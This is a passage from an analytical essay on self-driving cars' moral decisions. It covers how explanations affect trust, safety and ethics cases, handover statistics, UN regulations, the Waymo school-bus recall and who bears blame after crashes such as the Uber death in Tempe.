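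This suggests that a car should explain early when it can. In an emergency it can only explain afterwards, when explanations have had the least encouraging results. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises an evacuation experiment in which a robot's attempts to win back trust likewise worked less well after its mistake than during the incident.

Detailed explanations seem to help when people have time for them. In *REX* (2024), users saw a robot repair a problem by itself. They trusted it more and were more satisfied when it gave its reasoning than when it named only the general type of problem. A remote operator or an investigator could use that much detail, but a passenger in a braking car couldn't.

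Reviews differ on how well a system can repair trust after a failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes explanations, apologies and promises to improve as consistently the most effective strategies. *When Robots Say No* calls the evidence mixed and cites an experiment in which no strategy fully restored trust after repeated failures. Both can be right, because even the most effective strategies may not work very well.

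### Justifying a decision that people disagree with

An explanation can be clear and still leave people angry about the decision. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* starts from the observation that norms often conflict. When a robot has to break one norm to follow another, somebody will disapprove whatever it does.

The researchers compared justifications, which name the norms and values that an action upheld, with mere explanations. In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. One experiment was designed to establish this effect, and the other two to repeat it and extend it to new cases.

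This was true even for people who disagreed with what the robot had done. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

Suppose the company justifies the car's decision in the opening case by saying that everyone's injuries count equally. Someone who thinks the car should have protected the pedestrian could reject the decision but still learn what the car will do next time. That is a sensible reason to trust it more, as long as the car actually follows that principle.

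Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found a less comforting result with 44 students. Each student followed a partner, a robot for half of them and a soldier for the others, through a virtual area containing hidden explosives. On each of two missions, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. After one, the partner explained that a sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. After the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

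The students rated three aspects of trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is concern for the student's interests, and integrity is keeping to acceptable principles.

| Aspect and explanation | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, deliberate choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
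| Benevolence, deliberate choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, deliberate choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the sensor repaired all three aspects of trust. Admitting to a choice repaired only ability, and the average rating for benevolence was lower after the explanation than before it. Some of the recovery may have come from continuing the mission without another explosion, since every mission included an explanation, but this can't account for the difference between the two explanations. The robot and the soldier fared about equally well, so the double standard that Mayer and colleagues found did not appear here.

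The statement about the quickest route was a kind of justification, because it named the goal of the choice. It may have failed because the students were in danger themselves, while people in the justification experiments were judging as observers. Saving time is also a weak reason for exposing someone to explosives. If the partner had chosen the route to reach a wounded soldier, the students might have been more forgiving. Kox and colleagues didn't test this, so their results limit the earlier finding but don't refute it.

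A car company has to worry about the people its policy put at risk. An honest statement that the car put the pedestrian in more danger to spare the cyclist may satisfy newspaper readers but not the pedestrian's family. The experiment also suggests that companies have an incentive to lie, since they could repair more trust by calling a deliberate choice a sensor fault.

It may also matter that the justification comes from a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study from August, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and others by language models. People guessed the source better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time.

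Overall, participants did not agree more with the human justifications than with the machine ones, and they favoured the machine's in particularly difficult moral scenarios. But they were less likely to agree with a justification they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. They also tended to disagree with language about costs and benefits, such as the number of lives saved.

Both tendencies would reduce trust in a typical message from a self-driving car. People know that it comes from a machine, and "this path had the lowest total risk" is a cost-benefit argument. A company could avoid the first problem by having an employee sign the message, and the second by leaving out the calculation. But if the car did choose by comparing total risks, leaving this out would make the explanation less accurate.

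### When a justification is too persuasive

A persuasive justification can make a passenger trust a robotaxi more than its decisions warrant. Suppose the robotaxi decides well in 90 out of 100 doubtful situations, and the passenger can press a button to stop it. Without a justification, the passenger lets it continue 60% of the time, whether its decision is good or bad. With one, this rises to 80% in both cases, so the passenger accepts 72 good decisions instead of 54, but also 8 bad ones instead of 6.

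A questionnaire would probably record this as a success. But if a bad decision does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the 2 extra bad decisions do more harm than the 18 avoided stops would have done. A useful justification would make the passenger more likely to accept good decisions and less likely to accept bad ones.

Kox and colleagues' experiment may have produced undeserved trust. After the partner said its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, ratings of its ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The students still had to follow this partner, and nobody had told them of a better sensor. The statement gave them good reason to believe the partner meant well, but little reason to think it more capable. People may rate a partner more highly for a frank admission without taking in what the admission implies.

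People have some defences against false explanations. In a 2026 experiment, Vonasch and co-authors studied an offer of a cookie and 2 dollars, which a person or robot explained by saying that they had eaten cookies with friends. This explanation was implausible from a robot, which lowered trust and made people less willing to accept the offer. But people judged the explanation by its plausibility, so they would easily accept a false statement that a car stayed in its lane to protect a cyclist if there had been a cyclist in the next lane.

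A system's factual claims are easier to check than its claims about values. If a screen shows "Road clear" while a child is standing in front of the car, the passenger can see that something is wrong. But the passenger can't check "All injuries count equally" by looking out the window. Checking that claim requires the planner's weights or a long series of its decisions, which a regulator might obtain but a passenger will not.

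These experiments don't show whether justifications cause over-trust in practice, because they didn't separate justifications that deserved belief from those that didn't. A direct test would give two simulated cars the same statement of principle but program only one to follow it. If people came to rely on both equally, the statement would be raising trust regardless of how the car behaved. If they gradually relied less on the car that didn't follow the principle, justifications would be safer to use, although the first few passengers would still be at risk.

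### From written stories to moving vehicles

Much of the research on moral decisions uses short written stories, so its results may not predict what people do in a real car. Someone reading a story knows exactly who will die and has no reason to be afraid, while a passenger may not realise that the car has made a moral choice and mostly notices the braking.

The simulator studies at least let readers compare what people say with what they do. In the Delft study, people with higher trust scores pressed the buttons slightly less often. The correlation was about −0.28 in both the voice and text groups, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship. With only 18 people in each group, this could easily be due to chance.

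*When Three Share the Ride* reports a stronger correlation of −0.41 between stated trust and time spent holding the button, but one measure still accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. The correlation may also overstate the link. The paper attributes it to the automated rides alone, but its statistics imply 120 pairs of scores, and 36 people on two automated rides would give only 72. Adding the 24 passengers on each of the two human-driven rides gives exactly 120. If the calculation included those rides, part of the correlation may just reflect that people trusted human drivers more on both measures.

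Simulator studies also have limits, because nobody in them can get hurt. Avgousti notes that participants could treat the ride as a game, which would give them different reasons for pressing a button. A person might intervene out of curiosity in a simulator but out of fear on the road, and a count of interventions would not distinguish the two.

Written stories are a better guide to public reaction, since most people learn about a driverless-car crash by reading about it, which puts them in much the same position as Mayer and colleagues' participants. The study's result is therefore good reason to expect people to criticize a car more than a driver who did the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about whether those critics would refuse to ride in one.

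None of these experiments compares acting at once, deferring and explaining in the same urgent moral decision. Du and colleagues came closest, since their four rides included one where the car just acted, one where it explained, and one where the driver could approve its action. But the rides involved ordinary driving, where the driver had time to reply and there was no choice between victims. Researchers could present the opening case in all three ways in a simulator, but most people would not answer in time when the car asked, and their trust in it might then depend on whether it had started to brake while it waited.

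## Showing before use that the system will decide acceptably

A regulator has to decide whether to allow an autonomous car on the road before passengers can try it. The manufacturer therefore has to show in advance that the car will handle urgent moral decisions acceptably, including ones it has never faced. Engineers usually make this kind of argument in a safety case. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted the method after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*.

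### A small safety case

A safety case begins with a claim about a system in a stated setting. Engineers divide the claim into sub-claims, attach evidence to each, and write down their assumptions. For the car in the opening case, the claim could be that its response to a pedestrian who steps into the road poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
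|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian as soon as she is visible | Track tests with dummies | The sensors respond to dummies as they do to people |
| It brakes within 0.2 seconds, at 8 metres per second squared | Track measurements | The road is dry and the tyres are sound |
| It steers only into free space | Thousands of simulated crossings | Simulated cyclists move like real ones |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Comparison with a careful human driver, and a published defence of the rule | A careful driver is the right standard |

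This layout makes the argument easier to challenge. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 5 metres per second squared, it would hit the pedestrian at about 36 km/h instead of 24. The manufacturer could keep its cars off the road in the rain, or limit them to about 43 km/h so that they would hit her no faster than 24 km/h. Either way, it would need evidence that the cars can detect a wet road.

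Better measurements can't settle the last sub-claim. Standards for road vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that a safety case therefore rests on the risk that remains after engineers have done their work. Tests can measure that risk, but somebody still has to judge whether imposing it on a pedestrian is reasonable.

### Adding fairness and autonomy

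Porter and colleagues at the University of York extend the method from safety to ethics. Their top claim is that using the system in a particular place will be ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The sub-claims, taken from medical ethics, are that the system should benefit people, do them no unjustified harm, respect their autonomy, and be fair in all three respects. Transparency supports the other principles because outsiders need information to check the argument.

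Their example is a robotaxi service that carries people from a city's main railway station. The team lists what each group gains, what risks it bears and how the service limits the group's choices. Passengers get easier travel but may lose some privacy. Pedestrians may get safer streets and cleaner air, but they also face some risk of injury, and the cars film them. Taxi drivers may lose their jobs.

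The team then compares each group's risks and benefits. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, which for taxi drivers might be retraining. Porter and colleagues would not deploy the service if the team can't meet these conditions. The team also checks that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being hard for disabled people to use. Finally, experts and the people affected adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

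A planner could pass a safety case and fail this test. In the earlier example, path A endangered one pedestrian, and path B spread a slightly higher total risk over three other people. A manufacturer could defend path A in a safety case because it leads to fewer injuries. In an ethics case, people who mostly walk could object, and the manufacturer would need an answer, such as making the vehicle drive more slowly where many people walk.

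Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure harms such as anxiety and what counts as an undue limit on autonomy. Their method also requires somebody to decide which objections are reasonable, and they warn that the richest parties could dominate the discussion. A cyclist might accept the service as a whole but reject how it weighs her injury against a passenger's in an emergency, so the rule for emergencies needs its own sub-claim. A later method, *E-LENS* (2025), derives the ethical claims from users' requirements, which could leave out the cyclist if "user" means the person who ordered the car.

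### Evidence for acting at once

Simulation suits a system that acts at once on preset rules. Engineers can run thousands of emergencies overnight and repeat them after every change to the software. But 3,000 runs of almost the same crossing show little about the other crossings in a city, so the scenarios have to vary as real traffic does. The simulated people also have to react to the car, which they did not do in the Munich planner's tests.

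A simulation can count the injuries on path A and path B, but it can't show which path is fairer. The manufacturer has to make that case by publishing its rule, giving reasons for it, and answering the people who would bear the risk. It can also use simulation to show how much the disputed value matters, by reporting how often giving it a different weight would have changed the car's path.

### How many handovers are enough

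When a car defers to the person in the driver's seat, the outcome depends partly on how quickly that person responds. The manufacturer can't specify this response time the way it can specify brakes that work within 0.2 seconds, so the evidence has to come from trials with people like its customers.

To show with 95% confidence that handovers fail less than once in 1,000 times, the manufacturer would need 2,995 successful handovers in a row. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, and with f at 1 in 1,000, this first falls below 5% at that number. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives about the same answer. The table applies the calculation to studies described earlier, generously assuming that none of their takeovers failed.

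| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they could rule out |
|---|---|
| 57 (one for each driver in Liang and colleagues' simulator) | 1 in 20 |
| 513 (all nine takeovers by each driver) | 1 in 172 |
| 1,143 (takeovers reported from real roads) | 1 in 382 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |

The figure for 513 is too favourable, because nine takeovers by one alert driver are weaker evidence about other people than nine takeovers by nine drivers. The drivers on real roads were probably trained to watch for problems. If one handover fails during the test, the manufacturer needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995.

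A good design can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails once in 2,000 handovers has half the allowed failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even at one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

More trials won't help if the claim is false. On the log-normal curve used earlier, about 1.5 drivers in 1,000 still haven't responded after ten seconds, the usual wait under UN Regulation No. 157. A test of 2,995 handovers would produce four or five failures.

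The case is easier to make for a car that brakes while it asks the driver, because harm then requires both the driver and the car's own manoeuvre to fail. If each fails less than once in 32 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together less than once in 1,000 times. Showing a rate of 1 in 32 with 95% confidence takes only about 95 trials without a failure for each, though confidence in both results together is then only about 90%. But the failures may not be independent, since fog can hide a pedestrian from the driver and the cameras at once. The manufacturer would have to test the driver and the car together in the conditions most likely to make both fail.

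Porter and colleagues suggest that a robotaxi should perhaps stop safely before handing control to anyone, so that its occupants aren't blamed for something they could hardly control. Stopping first also simplifies the evidence the manufacturer needs, because nobody has to take over at speed. The manufacturer still has to show that the car chooses safe places to stop.

### Evidence for remote advice and explanations

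Remote assistance works only if four steps succeed in turn: the car recognises that it needs help, the request reaches a free agent, the agent answers correctly, and the car uses the answer properly. For the whole process to fail less than once in 1,000 times, each step could fail at most about once in 4,000. Testing the whole process would take about 3,000 trials, compared with about 12,000 for each step tested separately, but it would show less about which step to fix.

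A company can collect much of this evidence cheaply by replaying recorded scenes with known answers and mixing them into agents' ordinary work, so that the agents don't know which requests are tests. One agent can answer hundreds of these, whereas a driver in a simulator might do nine takeovers. The company also needs to test staffing and networks separately under the worst conditions, because an average day doesn't show what happens during a power cut.

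Some countries also regulate remote operators. According to the French transport directorate (DGITM, 2024), operators in France need authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle, and a supervisor must check that they follow procedures. A driving licence does not show that an operator can interpret a blurred image of a school bus in a few seconds.

A manufacturer needs evidence that its system's explanations are faithful. Engineers can run the tests described earlier on a few thousand saved decisions, removing the object that an explanation cites or rewriting a model's stated reason. These tests take computing time but no volunteers, so a manufacturer whose cars save what the planner evaluated has little excuse for skipping them.

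### What standards and rules ask for

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020, is built around the safety case, the argument that a product is acceptably safe. It lists what that argument should cover but sets no failure rate that a vehicle must achieve. A manufacturer must therefore choose and defend its own target, such as one failure in 1,000.

ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), deals directly with ethics. It covers lane changes, conflicts with other road users and collisions the vehicle can't avoid. It also describes driving action policies, which are conditions the software must confirm before it acts. For example, a policy could forbid the car to leave its lane unless the next one is free.

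The standard advises designers on what to consider. It doesn't require any particular outcome, and it lets companies choose their own values and principles and certify themselves. Two manufacturers could follow it and program opposite responses to the same dilemma. Its stated scope is also limited to Level 5 vehicles, which would exclude Waymo's Level 4 cars. TAS Security's *Case study 3* presents a declaration of compliance as assurance for buyers and society that the design has addressed the ethical issues. That is true in a narrow sense, but a buyer could easily think that someone independent had approved the manufacturer's choices.

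The new UN rules have more legal force, though less than the announcements in June suggested. The forum voted for two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that each country can write into its own law. The law firm Sidley, analysing the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), judged that the United States almost certainly won't do so. Regulation No. 185 lets participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But on 30 July the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice that still listed Regulation No. 185 as a draft. The regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't do so before the end of January 2027.

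Both versions centre on the safety case. As Sidley describes the draft, the manufacturer must define where and when the system can drive, identify the hazards, and show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety, and regulators can challenge the credibility of its simulations and demand more tests. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must record safety data, report serious events, and revise its account of the hazards based on what it learns.

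The draft contains no numerical threshold. It requires a system that can't avoid a collision to "aim to mitigate" the severity. A manufacturer could defend either path A or path B under this rule, because the worst injury is less severe on path A, while the highest risk to any one person is lower on path B. The lack of numbers is reasonable for rules that have to cover many kinds of vehicle, but it means that much depends on how demanding regulators are.

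AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* reports that the system must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. The manufacturer therefore also needs evidence about the monitor that checks readiness, including how often it accepts a driver who is awake but hasn't understood the scene.

The rules are least developed on remote help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal according to which Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one term, remote termination. Under the proposal, regulators would distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention, and state which of them the regulation covers. Until they do, a company may be able to present a strong safety case for its software and include little about its remote agents. GlobalAutoRegs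 reports that regulators plan further amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it can be to confirm that a repair has worked. On 22 September 2025, one of its driverless cars came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the other side. Because Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving that July, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

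Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo's cars during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026), but violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not reached a finding.

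Reuters reported that most of the incidents happened after the update. But the fleet was growing, so the update could still have helped. Suppose the cars met three times as many stopped school buses after the update as before. If the update did nothing, 75% of the violations would come afterwards, but if it halved the violation rate, 60% still would. To tell the difference, NHTSA needs to know how many buses the cars met as well as how many they passed illegally.

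*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. Even 300 recorded encounters without a violation would rule out only a violation rate above about 1 in 100.

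Koopman also questions what earlier mileage proves. If the violations began in autumn 2025, the earlier miles came from different software and didn't predict how the new version would behave around school buses. After any update, a manufacturer can keep its old evidence only if it can show that the change didn't affect the relevant behaviour. Otherwise it has to start counting miles again.

The recall changed the software, but the software sometimes relies on remote agents. In January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote agent wrongly indicated that the bus's signals weren't active. A test would have counted this as a success if it ended when the car stopped, or if it supplied the right answer in place of the agent's. A safety case built on such tests would depend on the agents answering correctly, without any evidence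 that they do.

Nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved an agent, so this may explain only one of them. Waymo could close the gap by testing its agents on recordings of school buses, or by programming the car to stay stopped while it can see an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers. The second option would be easier to defend in a safety case because the claim would no longer depend on the agent.

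A reader of Koopman's article objected that fewer deaths and injuries overall might be worth some failures in rare cases. This is a serious argument, and children also benefit if the cars hit fewer pedestrians elsewhere. But the extra risk falls on children getting on and off buses, and an ethics case would cover whether the company could avoid that risk without giving up the benefit. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to do this by suspending service during the hours when school buses were running, but according to Koopman, Waymo refused.

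## Who is answerable after harm

Even an automated car with an excellent safety case may injure somebody, and people will then ask who must answer for the harm. Investigators, courts and the public can disagree about this partly because they mean different things by "responsibility".

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People are causally responsible for an injury if something they did, or failed to do, contributed to it. They are morally responsible if they also deserve blame, which usually requires some control over what happened and some understanding of what could happen. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can impose a penalty or remedy, such as a prison sentence or an order to pay compensation.

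In the opening case, the engineer who let the car drive at 50 km/h and the pedestrian who stepped out both contributed to the crash. The engineer deserves blame if she ignored evidence that 50 km/h was too fast beside parked vehicles. A passenger who was reading in the back contributed nothing and deserves no blame. The law can make an insurer compensate the pedestrian even though the insurer did nothing wrong.

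Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, meaning the duties that a job or a rule assigns to somebody. The manual imagined earlier gave the driver such a duty without enough time to carry it out. To measure how much a human really contributes, they calculate how uncertain the human's choice (X) remains once the system's output (Y) is known:

human share = H(X given Y) / H(X)

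H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose a system advises a remote operator to let a car go in half of cases and to hold it in the other half. The operator's share is 0 if they always follow the advice, 0.08 if they follow it 99% of the time, and 0.47 if they follow it 90% of the time.

This measure is a useful check on claims that a human is in control, but it is an average over many decisions, so it can't divide the blame for one crash. It also measures influence rather than judgement, so an operator who ignored the system and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1.

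### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is properly responsible for what the machines do. Their makers can't fully predict their behaviour and their users can't fully control it, so neither group meets the usual conditions for blame.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) review the replies in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. Some philosophers say there is no gap in responsibility, because even a complicated algorithm is a tool whose behaviour reflects the decisions of the people who made and used it. Others want a person of high standing to accept responsibility before anyone uses the machine. A few would hold the machine itself responsible, but critics answer that it is meaningless to punish something that can't suffer.

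The responsibility gap looks small for rules set in advance. If a planner takes path A because its parameter γ is 8 instead of 9, an engineer chose that number. The gap is more plausible when a neural network wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stop, since nobody chose that prediction. Even then, a company decided to put a system that makes unpredictable mistakes on a public street, and it can answer for that decision. There may be no single person whose fault matches the size of the harm, but the law can compensate victims without finding one.

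### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people stay responsible for an autonomous system as long as it remains under meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

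Neither condition requires a human to be driving. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian can meet both if its designers wanted it to protect pedestrians and somebody at the company understood how well it would do so. The Cruise robotaxi failed the tracking condition when it pulled over with a woman underneath it, because no human involved had a reason to want that. A human can also be involved without meeting the tracing condition. The Waymo agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin took part in the decision, but would meet the condition only if they properly understood what the car would do with the answer.

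The proposal leaves open whose reasons should count when people's reasons conflict. A car that protects its owner by endangering a pedestrian may track the owner's reasons perfectly. It is also hard to say how much understanding is enough when hundreds of engineers each know one part of the software.

### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the system and its maker.

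The best-known candidate is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car, driving itself at about 43 mph (69 km/h), hit and killed her. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise the car. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, which it needed to predict her path. It could not treat her as a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

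The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such emergencies, to avoid hard braking for false alarms. At 43 mph, the car would travel about 23 metres in that time, almost exactly the distance it needed to stop if it braked at 8 metres per second squared. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator had been looking at a phone and took the wheel only at the moment of impact.

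A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Elish's description, since the only person to face criminal punishment was the one nearest to the crash. But the operator was at fault. The job was to watch the road, and the NTSB named the failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash.

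The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about operators who stop paying attention. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. People who spend long periods watching a machine that usually works become inattentive, so Uber could have foreseen the operator's failure. The operator can deserve blame for looking away even though Uber is also to blame for relying on one person to stay attentive at all times.

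### Whom people blame when both fail

In 2020, Awad, Levine and six colleagues tested whether the public tends to blame the human in such cases. In their stories, a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver drove the car, while the second monitored and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

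When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, people put most of the blame on the second driver, whether human or machine. In the other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. The table shows how much more blame the human received than the machine in these stories.

| Study | People analysed | What they read | Extra blame on the human |
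|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story with an avoidable death | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | The same kind of story | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article, avoidable death | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same kind of article, representative US sample | 2.6 points |

The gap's direction is consistent, but its size varies. It was only 2.6 points in the most representative sample, and it was also small in the Study 3 dilemmas, which are the closest to an urgent moral decision. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported no reliable gap in those dilemmas among 586 people.

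Adding a human has a clearer effect. In Study 2, people gave a fully automated car 75.6 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian. When a human supervisor also failed to act, the car received 59.5 points for the same failure. A manufacturer could therefore escape some blame by putting a person in the driver's seat, even if that person made nobody safer.

The researchers don't know why this happens. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that people generally attribute events to other people rather than to chance or surroundings, and don't yet see a car's software as able to decide freely.

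Awad and Levine's team worried that juries would therefore let manufacturers off too lightly. They noted that before the 1960s, carmakers mostly escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because courts blamed the driver, and that the companies built cars that protect people in a crash only after regulation made them. On this view, regulators rather than juries should set the standard for shared control.

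Drivers in these stories could have prevented the death. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues asked whether people make allowances for a driver who couldn't. Partial automation makes drivers less ready to respond when the car fails and needs them at once. Participants recognised this but still put most of the blame on the driver. They seem to have assigned blame more by the driver's role than by the driver's ability to avoid the crash, which is how a moral crumple zone would form.

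### When the vehicle draws more blame

Experiments at Cardiff University found the opposite pattern. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents. The driver was an experienced human for half of the participants and an advanced computer system for the rest. Both drivers had an "impeccable safety record" and acted identically. Participants blamed the computer more in five of the six incidents. Across the incidents, the difference appeared only when there was a collision, not a near miss.

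The exception was a case in which passengers got off a bus and crossed the road in front of it, and people blamed the human driver more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human to see a stopped bus and anticipate pedestrians, but expect a computer to be better at reacting to a sudden event.

They tested this with 200 more people, varying how much warning the scene gave. In one version, a pedestrian stood at the kerb facing the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. People blamed the computer more when the warning signs were weak and the human more when they were strong. The effect was small but in the predicted direction.

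The Cardiff and American results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. In Cardiff, each participant judged one driver, human or computer, who had sole control. In the American studies, a human and a machine failed in the same car, so participants could shift blame from one to the other. People can blame a driverless car more than they would blame a human driver for the same act, yet blame the car less when a human on board should have stepped in. The double standard that Mayer and colleagues found, described earlier, also came from comparing a human driver with a car that drove itself.

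The wording of a study can also affect whom people blame. As Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff point out, a 2021 study by Liu and Du found that people blamed the automated system more than the human, even in a partly automated car. But that study described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness", so the two failures were not equivalent.

If people expect little foresight from a computer, they may be too lenient about the skill that self-driving cars most need to improve. In Santa Monica, the queue of cars outside a school was a strong sign that a child might appear. The Cardiff results suggest that the public would blame a human driver more than a robotaxi for missing that sign, even though the company's engineers had far longer than any driver to plan for such a scene.

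### One selectable option

People who supervise machines also judge their own responsibility, and the options on their screens affect that judgment. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Each flight had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds after the problem began, the video stopped, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with all six, others with four or two, and others with only one.

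In the last flight, every available action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had been offered a single action felt less responsible than those offered two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference.

The people given a single option made better decisions in the first nine flights, and made them faster. They could also have rejected the action. But across all the groups people did this in fewer than 2% of decisions, so a button to approve one recommendation did not give most of them a real choice.

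On the last flight, people with six options felt more responsible than people with one, even though nobody could have saved the drone. A company could therefore make its operators feel responsible by adding a second button that does no good. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say it would be unreasonable to hold operators responsible for them.

It is less clear whether people shifted the responsibility to the machine. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section includes a significant difference between one option and six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ. The participants were also volunteers without drone experience, and nobody could get hurt.

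### Explanations that shift blame

Lima and colleagues argue that a system's explanations can make it harder to find out who is responsible for harm, although they are meant to help. People blame an agent for acting on bad reasons, so a system that gives reasons after its decision may start to look like an agent that deserves blame. Attention then moves away from the company that designed it.

They also argue that explanations can shift blame to the people a system makes decisions about. A counterfactual explanation often tells these people what they could have done differently, which suggests that they had control. Suppose the car in the opening case produced this:

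> If the pedestrian had waited two seconds, the car would not have hit her.

This is true, but it makes the pedestrian's choice look like the one that mattered. A company could similarly shift blame to the person in the driver's seat by reporting that a takeover half a second earlier would have avoided the crash, without adding that few drivers could have managed it. The company can pick a scapegoat this way because it decides which counterfactual to publish.

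Defenders of explanations reply that without them nobody can trace a decision back to a designer at all. This is a good reply, and Lima and colleagues accept that responsible use of these systems requires explanations. The remedy is to publish counterfactuals about the company's choices as well:

> If the company had limited the car to 40 km/h on this street, the car would have stopped about two metres short of her.

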